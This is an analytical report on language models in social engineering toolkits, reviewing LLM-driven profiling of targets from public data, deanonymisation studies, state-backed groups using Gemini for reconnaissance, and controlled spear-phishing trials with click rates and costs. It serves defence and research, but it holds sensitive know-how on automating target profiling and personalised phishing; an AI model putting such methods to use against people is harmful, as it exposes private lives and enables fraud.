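# Language models in social engineering toolkits: automated pretexts, guidance from live data, and access controls

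## Social engineering toolkits and what a language model adds

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving a person into giving access, money or information. It doesn't require a computer: a stranger can carry an armful of boxes to a locked office door and wait for an employee to hold it open. Dana's thesis *Automated Social Engineering Tools* (St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences, Austria) counts Victor Lustig among the early social engineers. In 1925 he offered the Eiffel Tower to six scrap dealers and signed a contract of sale with one of them. Much of what swindlers want today is behind a login, and *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023) treats social engineering as a way to get around such barriers by targeting the people who operate the authentication instead of the authentication itself. The paper is pessimistic about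 technical fixes because the law never managed to eliminate confidence tricksters either. Abdelrahman, Alt and colleagues, in *Defining and Fortifying Against Cognitive Vulnerabilities in Social Engineering*, call social engineering the main vector for cyber attacks that work through people.

Software has automated parts of this work for years. A toolkit is software that combines stages of social engineering, either for crime or for an authorised test, which is a simulated attack that the target organisation has agreed to in writing. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, toolkit builders have also been able to use language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarise and hold a conversation.

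A pretext is the false identity and story that make a request seem legitimate. For the man with the boxes, it is the claim that he has a delivery for the third floor. An attacker needs information to build a pretext. In an example from the 2023 paper on contingency tables, a caller can persuade a call-centre operator or an IT support worker that he is a particular customer only if he already knows enough about that customer.

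Phishing is the sending of the same deceptive message to many people, such as the texts about a parcel awaiting collection that reached many Austrian phones in the spring of 2021. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) ranks it as the most common form of social engineering. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient, for example by emailing a bookkeeper about an invoice she is expecting. The difference between the two has largely been the amount of work involved, because someone had to find out about the invoice.

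An agent is a language model that can use tools and choose its next step. For example, a travel assistant might look up trains, check the user's calendar and then book a seat.

### The stages of an attack

Dana compares nine published models of how a social engineering attack unfolds. Five are cyclical and four are linear. The number of steps varies, but four stages recur under different names.

An attack begins with reconnaissance, the collection of information about a person or organisation. Kevin Mitnick and William Simon, whose 2002 four-phase cycle informs several later models, list sources including annual reports, marketing material, newspaper articles, websites and social media. Information gathered from such public sources is called open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Dana considers this stage decisive because the quality of the information affects every later stage.

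The tester then develops the pretext, or cover story. Christopher Hadnagy, a professional tester, gives this step its own level in his pyramid model. It comes after information gathering because the tester needs that information to judge which stories might work. Even then, a late discovery about the target can change the scenario or make it unworkable.

In the third stage the attacker contacts the target, tells the story and takes control of the exchange. The security company Imperva calls this the "hook", while Mitnick and Simon speak of developing rapport and trust. A single email may be enough, or the attacker may have to keep up a relationship for a long time.

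In the fourth stage, the attacker exploits that trust by asking for the password, the payment or the favour. If the answer is not enough, he returns to an earlier stage with what he has learned, which is why so many of the models are circular.

The models differ most in what happens afterwards. Imperva's ends with an exit, in which the attacker removes his traces and brings the story to a natural close. Hadnagy's ends with a report, because he works for clients who need to know what happened. Francois Mouton and his colleagues add a debriefing that should return the target to a normal emotional state. This is considerate in an authorised test, but in a crime it would also keep the victim from noticing the attack. Marcus Nohlberg and Stewart Kowalski add two cycles inside the attacker's, one for the victim and one for the defender, who can deter, protect, detect, respond and recover.

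### Toolkits before language models

The best-known toolkit for authorised tests is the Social-Engineer Toolkit (SET). Dave Kennedy, founder of the American security company TrustedSec, wrote it for penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack them and report the weaknesses. TrustedSec's page *The Social Engineering Toolkit (SET)* reports over two million downloads. The project's documentation, TrustedSec's *The Social-Engineer Toolkit (SET)*, describes guided attacks that security teams can use to test staff awareness and check that controls work. It permits use only with explicit permission and an agreed scope. However, the code is open, so this condition restrains only users who choose to follow it, and the download count does not show how many downloads were for authorised tests.

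Gophish is a narrower, open-source toolkit that businesses and penetration testers use to run simulated phishing campaigns and train employees to recognise them. In *A comparative analysis of phishing tools* (2025), Gophish had most of the features compared, and the paper describes it as widely used in industry.

Tools of this generation let an operator put up an imitation of a web page or send a message in bulk with a few menu choices. The operator still had to decide whom to approach, what story to tell, and what to answer if the target wrote back.

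Researchers had also tried to automate the answering. Dana describes a chatbot that Markus Huber and colleagues built in 2009 to carry out social engineering in a social network's chats, and another, Honeybot, that Tobias Lauinger and colleagues ran for 74 days. Honeybot sat between two real people who each believed they were talking directly to the other. It could start the conversation, steer the topic and get participants to click on links that the researchers had inserted. It relied on the two humans for most of the talk because software of the time could not keep up a convincing conversation by itself.

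Professional testers did not necessarily want more automation than this. In interviews for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), they spoke poorly of all-in-one tools. They said they avoid full automation in social engineering because they fear detection and have ethical qualms about using such a tool on people. Low demand may therefore partly explain the lack of an all-in-one toolkit. Criminals also fear detection, but they presumably don't have the same ethical qualms.

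### A study of 140 tools

The fullest survey of what free tools could do is an Austrian one, which Dana, Schrittwieser and Kieseberg described in a short article in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2026. They asked how far freely available tools are already automated and what that means for social engineering; which phases of an attack the tools support; how they work together, and whether any suite covers the whole process; and how reliable their results are. The researchers tried out more than 140 tools because academic proposals had come to differ so much from working software that they would have learned little from a literature review.

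Sorting the tools required a common scheme, but none of the nine published models fitted all of them. Dana therefore reduced the nine models to three phases: information gathering, attack preparation and attack execution. These phases work well for classifying software but rather poorly for describing the exchange between attacker and victim, which is the part that language models have since changed most. For example, Dana's mapping puts Mitnick and Simon's development and exploitation of trust under "preparation", although the attacker is already talking to the victim by then.

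Automation was strongest in information gathering, where tools could take over repetitive queries and searches across many sites. Dana credits the large OSINT community, which frequently publishes new tools and updates and whose members also use their skills to look for missing persons. In preparation, tools could only generate malicious attachments and bots and give some help with the wording of texts. Tools for execution were easy to use, even without special knowledge.

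No tool ran an attack from end to end. A person had to select the records from one program, check them and put them into the right format for the next. A few extensible suites covered a good part of the process, chiefly the research. One of them was Maltego, which maps the links between people, accounts and organisations. Dana rated Maltego and SET the most functional and reliable tools in his comparison, which excluded Gophish and similar products for awareness campaigns. He wrote that the gaps remained because social engineering changes course too often for a fixed script, and because a human has to decide whether a given piece of data suits the scenario.

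Reliability depended on where a tool got its data. Some tools searched archives or pages that a crawler had stored earlier, so their results could already be out of date. Others read live data, but among the free versions, only tools for social media platforms did, and they required an account. Facebook and Instagram blocked Dana's test accounts several times. He also found that information had become harder to get inside the European Union since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect, and that many search services returned results mainly for the United States. Query limits also restricted large-scale use, partly because Dana used only free versions and free access keys.

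On artificial intelligence, Dana and colleagues found the integration "relatively immature" and short of expectations.

### Which findings have aged

That last verdict reflects the state of AI in toolkits before ChatGPT. Dana's thesis, which contains the tests, relies on a literature search from August 2021 to January 2022, although a conference paper on the comparison appeared in 2024 and the magazine account in 2026.

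Later work from the same university has superseded it. *Social Engineering with AI* (November 2025) uses ordinary chatbots to research a target. It estimates that this takes seconds, compared with up to several hours by hand, and warns that the models may invent some of what they report. In another experiment, a chatbot posed as a customer support agent and got personal details from a user, changing its approach when the user objected. This shows that a cheap, simple set-up can sustain a pretext through a conversation, whereas Honeybot had to take its lines from two humans. The experiment does not show how often the deception would succeed, because the published dialogue is a single demonstration in which the researchers decided how the user would react.

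The finding that no system runs end to end is also out of date, at least for phishing by email. O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, report on work by Heiding and colleagues at Harvard in which language models identified potential targets, collected public information about them, wrote and sent personalised emails, and improved based on the results. That was a research system, so the narrower claim about freely available tools could still hold for a while. But by 2026, when Dana and colleagues wrote that end-to-end automation might "eventually" become possible, it had existed in a laboratory for at least a year, and criminals now sell kits with models built in. Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, examines whether a fully automated spear-phishing pipeline is feasible and, more usefully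 by now, whether automation makes the attack more effective.

Other results look more reliable. Information gathering is still the stage with the most tools, and later work does not contradict the finding that privacy law and platform rules reduce what those tools return. *Social Engineering with AI* repeats that specialist tools connect with each other only in selected cases, but bases this on earlier research, not a new test.

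A language model should be able to fill the gaps that Dana found, because selecting records, reformatting them and judging whether a detail fits a story are all reading and writing tasks. Schmitt and Flechais, in *Digital deception*, name three things that generative AI adds to social engineering: realistic content, better targeting and personalisation, and automated attack infrastructure. Language models are weaker at checking facts, but O'Neill and Heiding argue that this matters less in social engineering than elsewhere. A guessed password must be exactly right to be useful, whereas a person reading a message tends to fill in what is missing and overlook small flaws, so an approximation will often do. In May 2025 they also noted that many models had no access to current information and would not know, for instance, that a target had changed jobs. This limit was already easing by that November,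 when *Social Engineering with AI* described chatbots that searched the web and gave links for their answers.

### Three depths of integration

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift from standalone language models to models that make decisions within larger systems. In a toolkit, this shift has three levels. Each raises a different question of access control, which means any rules or mechanisms that determine who may use a model, tool or data source, and for what.

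At the shallowest level of integration, the model is a writing aid. A person asks a chatbot for a text, reads the answer and copies it into the toolkit by hand. For example, the spear-phishing experiment in *Social Engineering with AI* used chatbots to research the head of a medium-sized company and draft messages to him, which the researchers never sent. The toolkit doesn't change. The new question is who may use a general-purpose model for which kinds of text. This is hard for the company that runs the model to answer, because it sees the request but not who receives the message or whether it is sent, and a false payment reminder can read much like a real one.

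A toolkit can also call the model as a component. It sends the model what it knows about each person on a list and receives a finished text that can go out without anyone reading it. Access is then tied more to the account whose credentials the toolkit uses than to a person. If many criminals rent the same toolkit, the model's provider may know only the operator who rents it out. However, the provider can examine a stream of similar requests, which reveals more than a single request would. With an open-weight model, there is no account to close, because anyone can download the model and run it without the developer seeing its use.

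At the third depth, the model works as an agent that recommends or takes the next step. A model that only recommends is an agent in a loose sense, since a human still acts on the advice. An early conference paper, *Towards a Proof-of-Principle*, explores using a model as an "attack coach", and the criminal kit EvilTokens applies this idea to stolen mailboxes. A full agent searches, writes and replies itself, so it also decides whether a piece of data suits the scenario, which Dana thought only a human could do. The question of access then extends beyond the model to everything the agent can reach, such as search services, mailboxes and payment systems, and to whether a person must approve a step before it happens. Some of these controls require no knowledge of AI. Facebook and Instagram locked Dana's test accounts, which used no language model, in response to access they had not authorised.

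## How public data becomes a profile of a target

A language model can do the reading and sorting that older toolkits left to a person. It turns search results into a profile, a short account of the target that an attacker can use to choose a pretext.

### From scattered records to a profile

Most of the raw material is public. An employer lists its staff, a professional network shows someone's career, and a sports club posts its results. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a profiling agent on volunteers and showed them the results, and 75% found information that others had published without their consent. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records, add home addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives. Leaks add records that were never meant to be public. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, for example, exposed the data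 of 147 million people (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*). The researchers who have tested profiling used only public or volunteered data, so their results don't show what leaked records would add.

The model filters this material, matches it to one person and summarises what remains. Suppose a company's website names Jana Novak as head of accounts, a supplier thanks a J. Novak in its newsletter for trying out its invoicing system, and a race result lists a Jana Novak aged 19. The model discards pages that add nothing and infers that the J. Novak in the newsletter is probably the head of accounts, while the runner is probably someone else. It then writes that the head of accounts handles invoices and knows this supplier. Matching is the hard part, because a mistake there carries into everything that follows.

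Chen and colleagues sort the agent's output into three layers. The first holds direct identifiers, such as an email address, which an ordinary search would also find. The second holds facts that a text implies but doesn't state. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a hook turn is probably in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane. The third holds conclusions that appear in no single source. From one volunteer's posts about a hobby, the agent inferred a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed all of it. In a separate survey of 60 people, respondents rated this kind of conclusion as more invasive than the simpler kinds of information, although they disagreed about whether looking up public information invades privacy at all.

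### What web-connected models collected

Scraping software used to need custom code for each website, because every site lays out its pages differently. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models remove the need for custom code. The study compared three commercial models from July 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash), each working alone and connected to a search engine. In some tests, the connected models could also open pages and follow links.

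In the first task, the models received only the name of a university and had to list its computer science professors and find their contact details. The researchers repeated this for ten leading universities. Gemini refused. The other two did best when they could open pages:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
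| Office address found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

The percentages make the models look more accurate than they are, because Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if at least one of the five answers matched the data online. An attacker who asked once would do worse, and one who asked five times might not know which answer to believe. The 95.9% is the share of professors for whom a correct email address turned up at least once, although the paper's abstract calls it "precision", which normally means the share of a system's answers that are right. With a search engine alone, collecting one person's details took only about nine seconds and cost about two cents.

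The second task was to write social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Three language models, voting by majority, rated 93.9% of the posts "authentic". Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the models about nine times in ten, but neither the models nor the reviewers had genuine posts by the professors on the same subject for comparison.

The third task produced a figure, 46.67%, that surveys of the field repeat as a click rate, although nobody clicked on anything. Kim and colleagues recruited 60 people, 55% of them academic researchers and the rest professionals outside academia, and had the models write seven emails to each one, starting from the person's email address. The participants, who knew they were in a study, read the emails in an online questionnaire and answered a question about what they would probably do on receiving them. For the best-scoring of the seven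 types, 28 people (46.67%) answered that they would click the link. The abstract wrongly presents this share as an increase, saying that the models raised the click rate "by" 46.67%.

Comparing otherwise similar emails written with and without web search is a fairer way to measure what the profile contributes. With web search, the share of people who said they would click rose from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 21.7% to 26.7% for Claude, or six and three more people in a group of 60. The questionnaire included no harmless emails, so there is no way to tell how many of these people would say they'd click a link in any plausible message. The study used a survey partly for ethical reasons and partly to learn why people react as they do. The survey is better evidence about those reactions, such as the finding that participants found an email more believable when it matched their actual field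 of expertise. Field trials that sent real messages and counted clicks are a better guide to how often such emails work.

### How often the inferences are right

Later studies collected more than contact details. In the most thorough, Chen and colleagues gave their agent only the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and had people check every statement it produced. Run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were right, for less than $3. On GPT-4.1, it found about 101 facts, of which 79% were right. Human experts doing the same job found only 15 facts each, all of them correct.

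The comparison is less one-sided than the paper's claim that the agent surpasses human experts. At 79% accuracy, a profile of 101 facts contains about 21 false ones, and nothing marks them as false. The Gemini version was also slower than the experts, taking about 21 minutes per person compared with their 18. For an attacker who needs one good story about one person, 15 reliable facts may be more useful than 100 doubtful ones. The agent's advantage is that it can profile thousands of people without anyone doing the work.

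Chen and colleagues acknowledge that academics are unusually easy to profile, so they repeated the trial with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, this time running on GPT-4.1, produced about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers checked the facts about themselves and confirmed 92%, though the sample was small.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested the matching step by itself, measuring whether a model could connect a pseudonymous account to a real person. The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own professional profiles, so the correct answers were known, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess in the remaining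 cases, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who openly link their accounts are probably less careful than those who want to stay anonymous, and the researchers expect a lower success rate against more careful users.

The same team also tried the method on partly redacted interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, which suggests that removing names does not necessarily protect someone whose work is distinctive. However, the researchers had no confirmed identities to check against and judged the matches themselves.

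Other work measures single attributes, such as age, occupation or political preference. AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating agents described by Du and colleagues, infers such attributes from the unfiltered activity of pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues give its accuracy as 85–92%. Results are much weaker when the clues are indirect. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model inferred facts about people from the advertisements they saw online. It picked the right age bracket for 41% of them, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket, and was on average less than one bracket off. It got party preference right for 42% and struggled with income. An outsider cannot normally see which advertisements someone receives, so the risk comes more from software that can watch a browser than from an attacker working from public pages.

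These percentages can't be used to rank the results because each study used different people, data and definitions of a correct answer. Du and colleagues report that the field has no generally accepted benchmark. A good one would need many people's real online activity, labelled with sensitive facts about them, which is itself a privacy problem. They also warn that many earlier studies gave models tidy texts that researchers had selected for their personal clues. Models would probably perform worse on ordinary posts, which include jokes, arguments and football results.

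### Where profiles go wrong

Namesakes cause the most obvious errors. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after its AI-generated search summary falsely identified him as a sex offender, which lost him a concert, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). Gadget Review reported that the summary had confused him with a convicted man who shared his surname. MacIsaac ended the suit in August 2026 without a court decision, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). Although no attacker was involved, a profiling tool has to make the same match between a name and a person, usually with far less information available to correct a mistake.

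Conventional software also struggles to tell whether a record is about the right person. A study by He and colleagues examined paid services that search data brokers for a customer's records and ask for their removal. Customers had supplied at least their full name, email address and city, but only 41.1% of the records the services found were about them. Language models can weigh more context than a name and a city, but their task also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. When Lermen and colleagues matched professional profiles to forum accounts, holding the share of correct answers at 90%, they found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

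Old pages are harder to spot because they were once correct. An archived staff list can place someone in a department she left years ago. Chen and colleagues built their agent to replace or delete a fact when newer evidence contradicts it, but this only helps if the newer evidence is online. Phone numbers had the lowest success rates in the study by Kim and colleagues, who note that such details change over time, which also makes them difficult to verify.

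Models also produce false information, especially without web access. In a test by Kim and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web access listed 1,384 names of supposed computer science professors, of which 795 were correct. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o without search made about four claims per person, none of them correct. Web search raised its accuracy to 71%. Even with search and extra reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the researchers' agent made about 17 claims per person, of which fewer than 4% were true.

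A model can find little about someone who has little presence online. Among the non-academic professionals in the study by Kim and colleagues, up to 40.7% said that nothing in an email matched them, even when the model had searched the web. Among the researchers, whose universities publish their projects and interests, the figure never exceeded 12.1%. People are also easier to identify when they write more. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to match each user's halves. They succeeded for 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and for 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

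Errors in a profile often matter little to an attacker. A message with a wrong detail may fail or arouse suspicion, but the next one costs only a few cents. The error is harder to dismiss for a person who has been confused with someone else.

### What Google saw North Korean and Iranian groups do

Evidence that attackers use models for profiling comes mainly from the companies that run the models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and describes several groups that used Google's Gemini to research people.

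The North Korean group that Google calls UNC2970 concentrates on the defence industry and poses as corporate recruiters. It used Gemini to summarise open-source intelligence on high-value targets, looked for information about large defence and cybersecurity companies, and mapped technical jobs and their salaries. This research fits the recruiter pretext, and a real recruiter might ask for much the same information. Google's analysts also say that the activity blurs the line between professional research and reconnaissance.

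APT42, which works for the Iranian government, used Gemini to find official email addresses and research potential business partners so that it could approach a target with a credible story. In some cases the group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked it to suggest a persona or scenario likely to get a reply. Unlike in the North Korean case, the model therefore helped turn the profile into a pretext. APT42 also used Gemini to translate text and understand unfamiliar phrases.

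The link between this research and attacks varies in strength. Google saw an unattributed group, UNC6418, search for particular email addresses and account credentials, then soon afterwards phish all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, collected details on individuals, including some in Pakistan. Google saw no attack follow directly from this, though it later saw the group go after similar targets in Pakistan. Google also describes research by UNC2970 and APT42 but does not trace it to a particular victim.

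Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and says it has seen no "breakthrough capabilities" that change the threat fundamentally. The cases and this assessment both come from one company's view of its own product. Google can see what a group asks Gemini, but not what the group does with a competitor's model or with an open-weight model on its own machines, and Temp.HEX did use other AI tools. Google also cannot count users whose requests looked too ordinary to attract attention. A report of this kind can show that state-backed groups use a model for profiling, but not whether the profiles were accurate. Without a comparison group, it cannot show whether the attackers would have done as well with a search engine and more time.

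### Controls on the data

Controls on personal data take effect before any model reads it, so they are equally useful against open-weight and commercial models. But people mostly don't control the data used to profile them. All the volunteers in the second trial by Chen and colleagues said the information was beyond their control. The researchers also tested whether people could defend themselves by planting instructions or false facts on a personal page to mislead profiling software, but this worked in at most 0.23% of attempts.

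The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies to personal data even if it is already public. An organisation that collects such data needs a legal basis and should keep no more than its purpose requires, and people can demand deletion in many circumstances. Chen and colleagues argue that the regulation depends too much on explicit identifiers. This understates its scope, because its definition of personal data covers information about anyone who can be identified indirectly, which includes an inferred profile. In practice, criminals ignore the law, so it reduces exposure only through the publishers, platforms and brokers that obey it.

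There is little evidence that it does so. Dana noticed in his testing that his tools returned less about people in the EU, but he did not compare the same people before and after the law. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers file requests for erasure, and the original pages and later the copies disappeared. This shows that deletion can work when someone knows exactly which page to complain about, but not how often it does. Archives and mirrors may still keep what the first publisher removes. Deletion also harms journalists, historians and people looking for missing relatives, who rely on the same pages. The GDPR makes exceptions for free expression, archives and research, but a small publisher may find it easier to delete a page than to defend it.

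California's Delete Act of 2023 has let residents send a single free deletion request to all registered data brokers through a state website since January 2026. Since August, the brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete matching records. The law excludes much publicly available information, including government records, so it would not remove a staff page or a property register.

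The best evidence on broker deletion predates this system. In a study by He and colleagues, 71 people in the United States each subscribed to one of four commercial removal services. After 30 days, brokers had deleted an average of 48.2% of the records the services had found. A legal duty to delete may achieve more than a paid service's request, but it can only reach brokers that register. Of the brokers that ten removal services claimed to cover, 71.7% were on none of the four state registers that existed at the time, although some may not have met the legal definition of a broker.

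Deletion also depends on matching records to the right person, and is prone to the same errors as profiling. If most of the records a service finds belong to someone else, it may delete a stranger's data, and to avoid this it needs more personal details from its customer. Removal hinders businesses that use broker data to check identities or detect fraud, and people trying to trace an heir or an old friend.

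Query limits restrict how many pages or records one user can retrieve. Lermen and colleagues suggest them, along with detecting automated scraping and limiting bulk downloads, but tested none of these measures. Dana ran into query limits when he tried to use free tools on a large scale, which suggests that they slow mass collection. They can do little to protect an individual target, because the agent in the volunteer trial drew on about nine web addresses per person, and a limit low enough to stop that would also stop an ordinary reader. Researchers, archivists and others with a good reason to collect many records are the most likely to notice a limit. Lermen and colleagues, for example, needed thousands of Reddit histories to measure the risk.

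An organisation can also publish less about its staff. The gap between academics and other professionals in the study by Kim and colleagues supports this indirectly, since people with detailed pages received emails that fitted them better. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the study did not test the effect of shortening a directory. Kim and colleagues propose milder measures, such as asking automated crawlers to stay away from staff pages, or scrambling the details until a visitor takes a deliberate step. An attacker's agent can ignore the request, although well-behaved crawlers will respect it. A page that turns crawlers away may also disappear from search engines, and blind visitors' screen readers could fail to read scrambled details.

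Chen and colleagues found that 15 of 49 PDF files their agent collected contained hidden data naming the author and the software that produced the file, and that 7 of 49 images still had camera details, in some cases with a location. A website can strip this data automatically, and few readers would miss it. Names, roles and direct phone numbers are harder to remove, because students need to find supervisors and suppliers need to find the person who pays invoices. A shared departmental address lets them make contact without the site naming an employee, but someone then has to read the mailbox and pass the messages on.

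## What controlled trials show about machine-written pretexts

A profile helps an attacker only if a message based on it works better than a generic one. Several teams have tested this by sending people such messages and counting the clicks. In all of their trials, automatically personalised emails drew more clicks than generic ones. The results conflict on whether they draw as many clicks as emails written by skilled humans, largely because the teams set up their comparisons differently.

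### 101 volunteers and four kinds of email

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested the end-to-end research system that O'Neill and Heiding had described a year earlier. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, for a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded.

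The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email. Everyone in the expert group received the same email, which the researchers wrote following published guidance on persuasion. For the third group, the tool looked up each person online, wrote a profile, then composed and sent an individual email without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but two researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email was sent.

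| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |

Human help made no measurable difference. The researchers corrected the profile for 8% of the emails and the text of 48%, mostly by changing a few words. They also graded the profiles: 88% were correct and sufficient, 8% were about the right person but had too little detail, and 4% described somebody else. The sign-up survey made profiling easier because it gave the tool each person's field and place of study or work.

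The results are older than their publication date suggests. GPT-4o did most of the online research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails, both 2024 models. The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* described the same trial in December 2024.

### What 14 clicks from 26 people can show

Twenty-six people give only a rough estimate of how a larger population would behave. A 95% confidence interval expresses how rough. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Heiding and colleagues use Wilson's method, which suits small groups. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of people and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are:

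(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the fully automated emails, *p* is 14/26, or 0.538, and *n* is 26. The centre of the interval is 0.612 ÷ 1.148 = 0.534, and the margin is 0.205 ÷ 1.148 = 0.179. The interval therefore runs from 35% to 71%.

The trial's results are enough to conclude that the automated emails beat the control email, whose interval ends at 29%, but not that they matched the experts' emails. The 95% interval for the difference between those two groups runs from 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the machine's. The trial found no difference, but it could easily have missed a large one. The researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. They had planned their sample for a large effect, such as the one between the control group and the others.

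In a trial this small, a minor accident can shift a group's click rate. A formatting error affected 11 of the 24 emails in the expert group, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the experts' intended email would have had a click rate closer to 38% than 54%.

### The estimate of a fiftyfold profit

Heiding and colleagues also estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. In their model, the expected profit from one email is

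*m* × *p* × *q* − *w* × *t* − *C*

where *m* is the income from a successful attack, *p* the chance of a click, *q* the chance that a click leads to income, *w* the hourly wage the attacker could earn elsewhere, *t* the hours of human work per email and *C* the other costs per email.

The click rates come from the trial, but most of the other values come from elsewhere. The income of $136 per success is an industry average. The researchers found no credible figure for *q*, so they used conversion rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% from legitimate marketing. They set the wage at either the American average of $34.55 or a global average of $2.25.

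With the middle conversion rate, an email brings in about $1.72 whether a machine or an expert wrote it, but the economic model assumes one minute of human work for an automated email and half an hour for an expert's. At the lower wage, the automated attacker makes a profit of $98 an hour and the expert $1.20, a ratio of about 80. At the highest conversion rate, the profits are $342 and $9.40, a ratio of about 36. None of the calculations gives a ratio of 50, and in the remaining cases there is no meaningful ratio because the expert loses money.

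The half-hour is the weakest assumption. The experts in the trial wrote one email for the whole group, so half an hour of work would come to 75 seconds per recipient, close to the machine's one minute. The researchers reply that such an email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible but untested. The economic model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

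Building the tool would cost a further $16,120 by the paper's estimate. At the lower wage, a campaign would have to reach 2,832 people to break even at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle rate and 45,860 at the lowest. These figures contradict the paper's claim that automation becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets whatever the conversion rate. At the middle rate, an automated campaign of that size would lose money, while one run by experts would make a small profit. The estimate does support the more modest conclusion that automated emails are far cheaper to produce than individually written ones, if they get roughly as many clicks.

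### An experiment on a whole university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested far more people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They built the experiment into the regular phishing training for staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their system started from only an email address and found public information for 4,010 of 7,741 addresses, so it could not have personalised an email for nearly half of the staff.

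The researchers used small open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families to write personalised emails to 3,310 people. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics card. The researchers avoided commercial services for these emails, partly for privacy and partly because they assumed that a careful attacker would do the same. A senior researcher with phishing experience wrote by hand to another 100 people, chosen at random, using the same kind of web information and the same set of invented senders. The researcher had five minutes to read and two to write each email. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a template adapted from earlier training or a message written by GPT-4o.

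| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's own figure for the first row is 10.0% because the paper divides clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. For the other rows, it divides by the emails delivered. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%.

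Chance does not explain the human's lead. The 95% interval for 24 clicks out of 99 runs from 17% to 33%, well above the machine's rate. But one person wrote all of those emails, and another expert might have done better or worse.

The automated emails cost about three cents each in search and computing, or $120 for 4,010 of them, and took 45 seconds apiece. That works out to around 30 cents per click. The human writer needed about 29 minutes per click, which costs roughly $1 at the global average wage Heiding and colleagues used and $17 at the American one. Automated emails can therefore be a cheaper way to get clicks even when they are less persuasive than a human's.

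### Where the figure of 2.74 comes from

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. This figure pools all the personalised emails, including those written by hand. Together they drew 354 clicks from 3,276 delivered emails (10.8%), compared with 144 from 3,653 (3.9%) for emails without personalisation. The personalised emails written by language models had a click rate of 10.0%, which is only about 2.6 times the 3.9% rate. They nevertheless present 2.74 as the increase an attacker could achieve with language models for $120.

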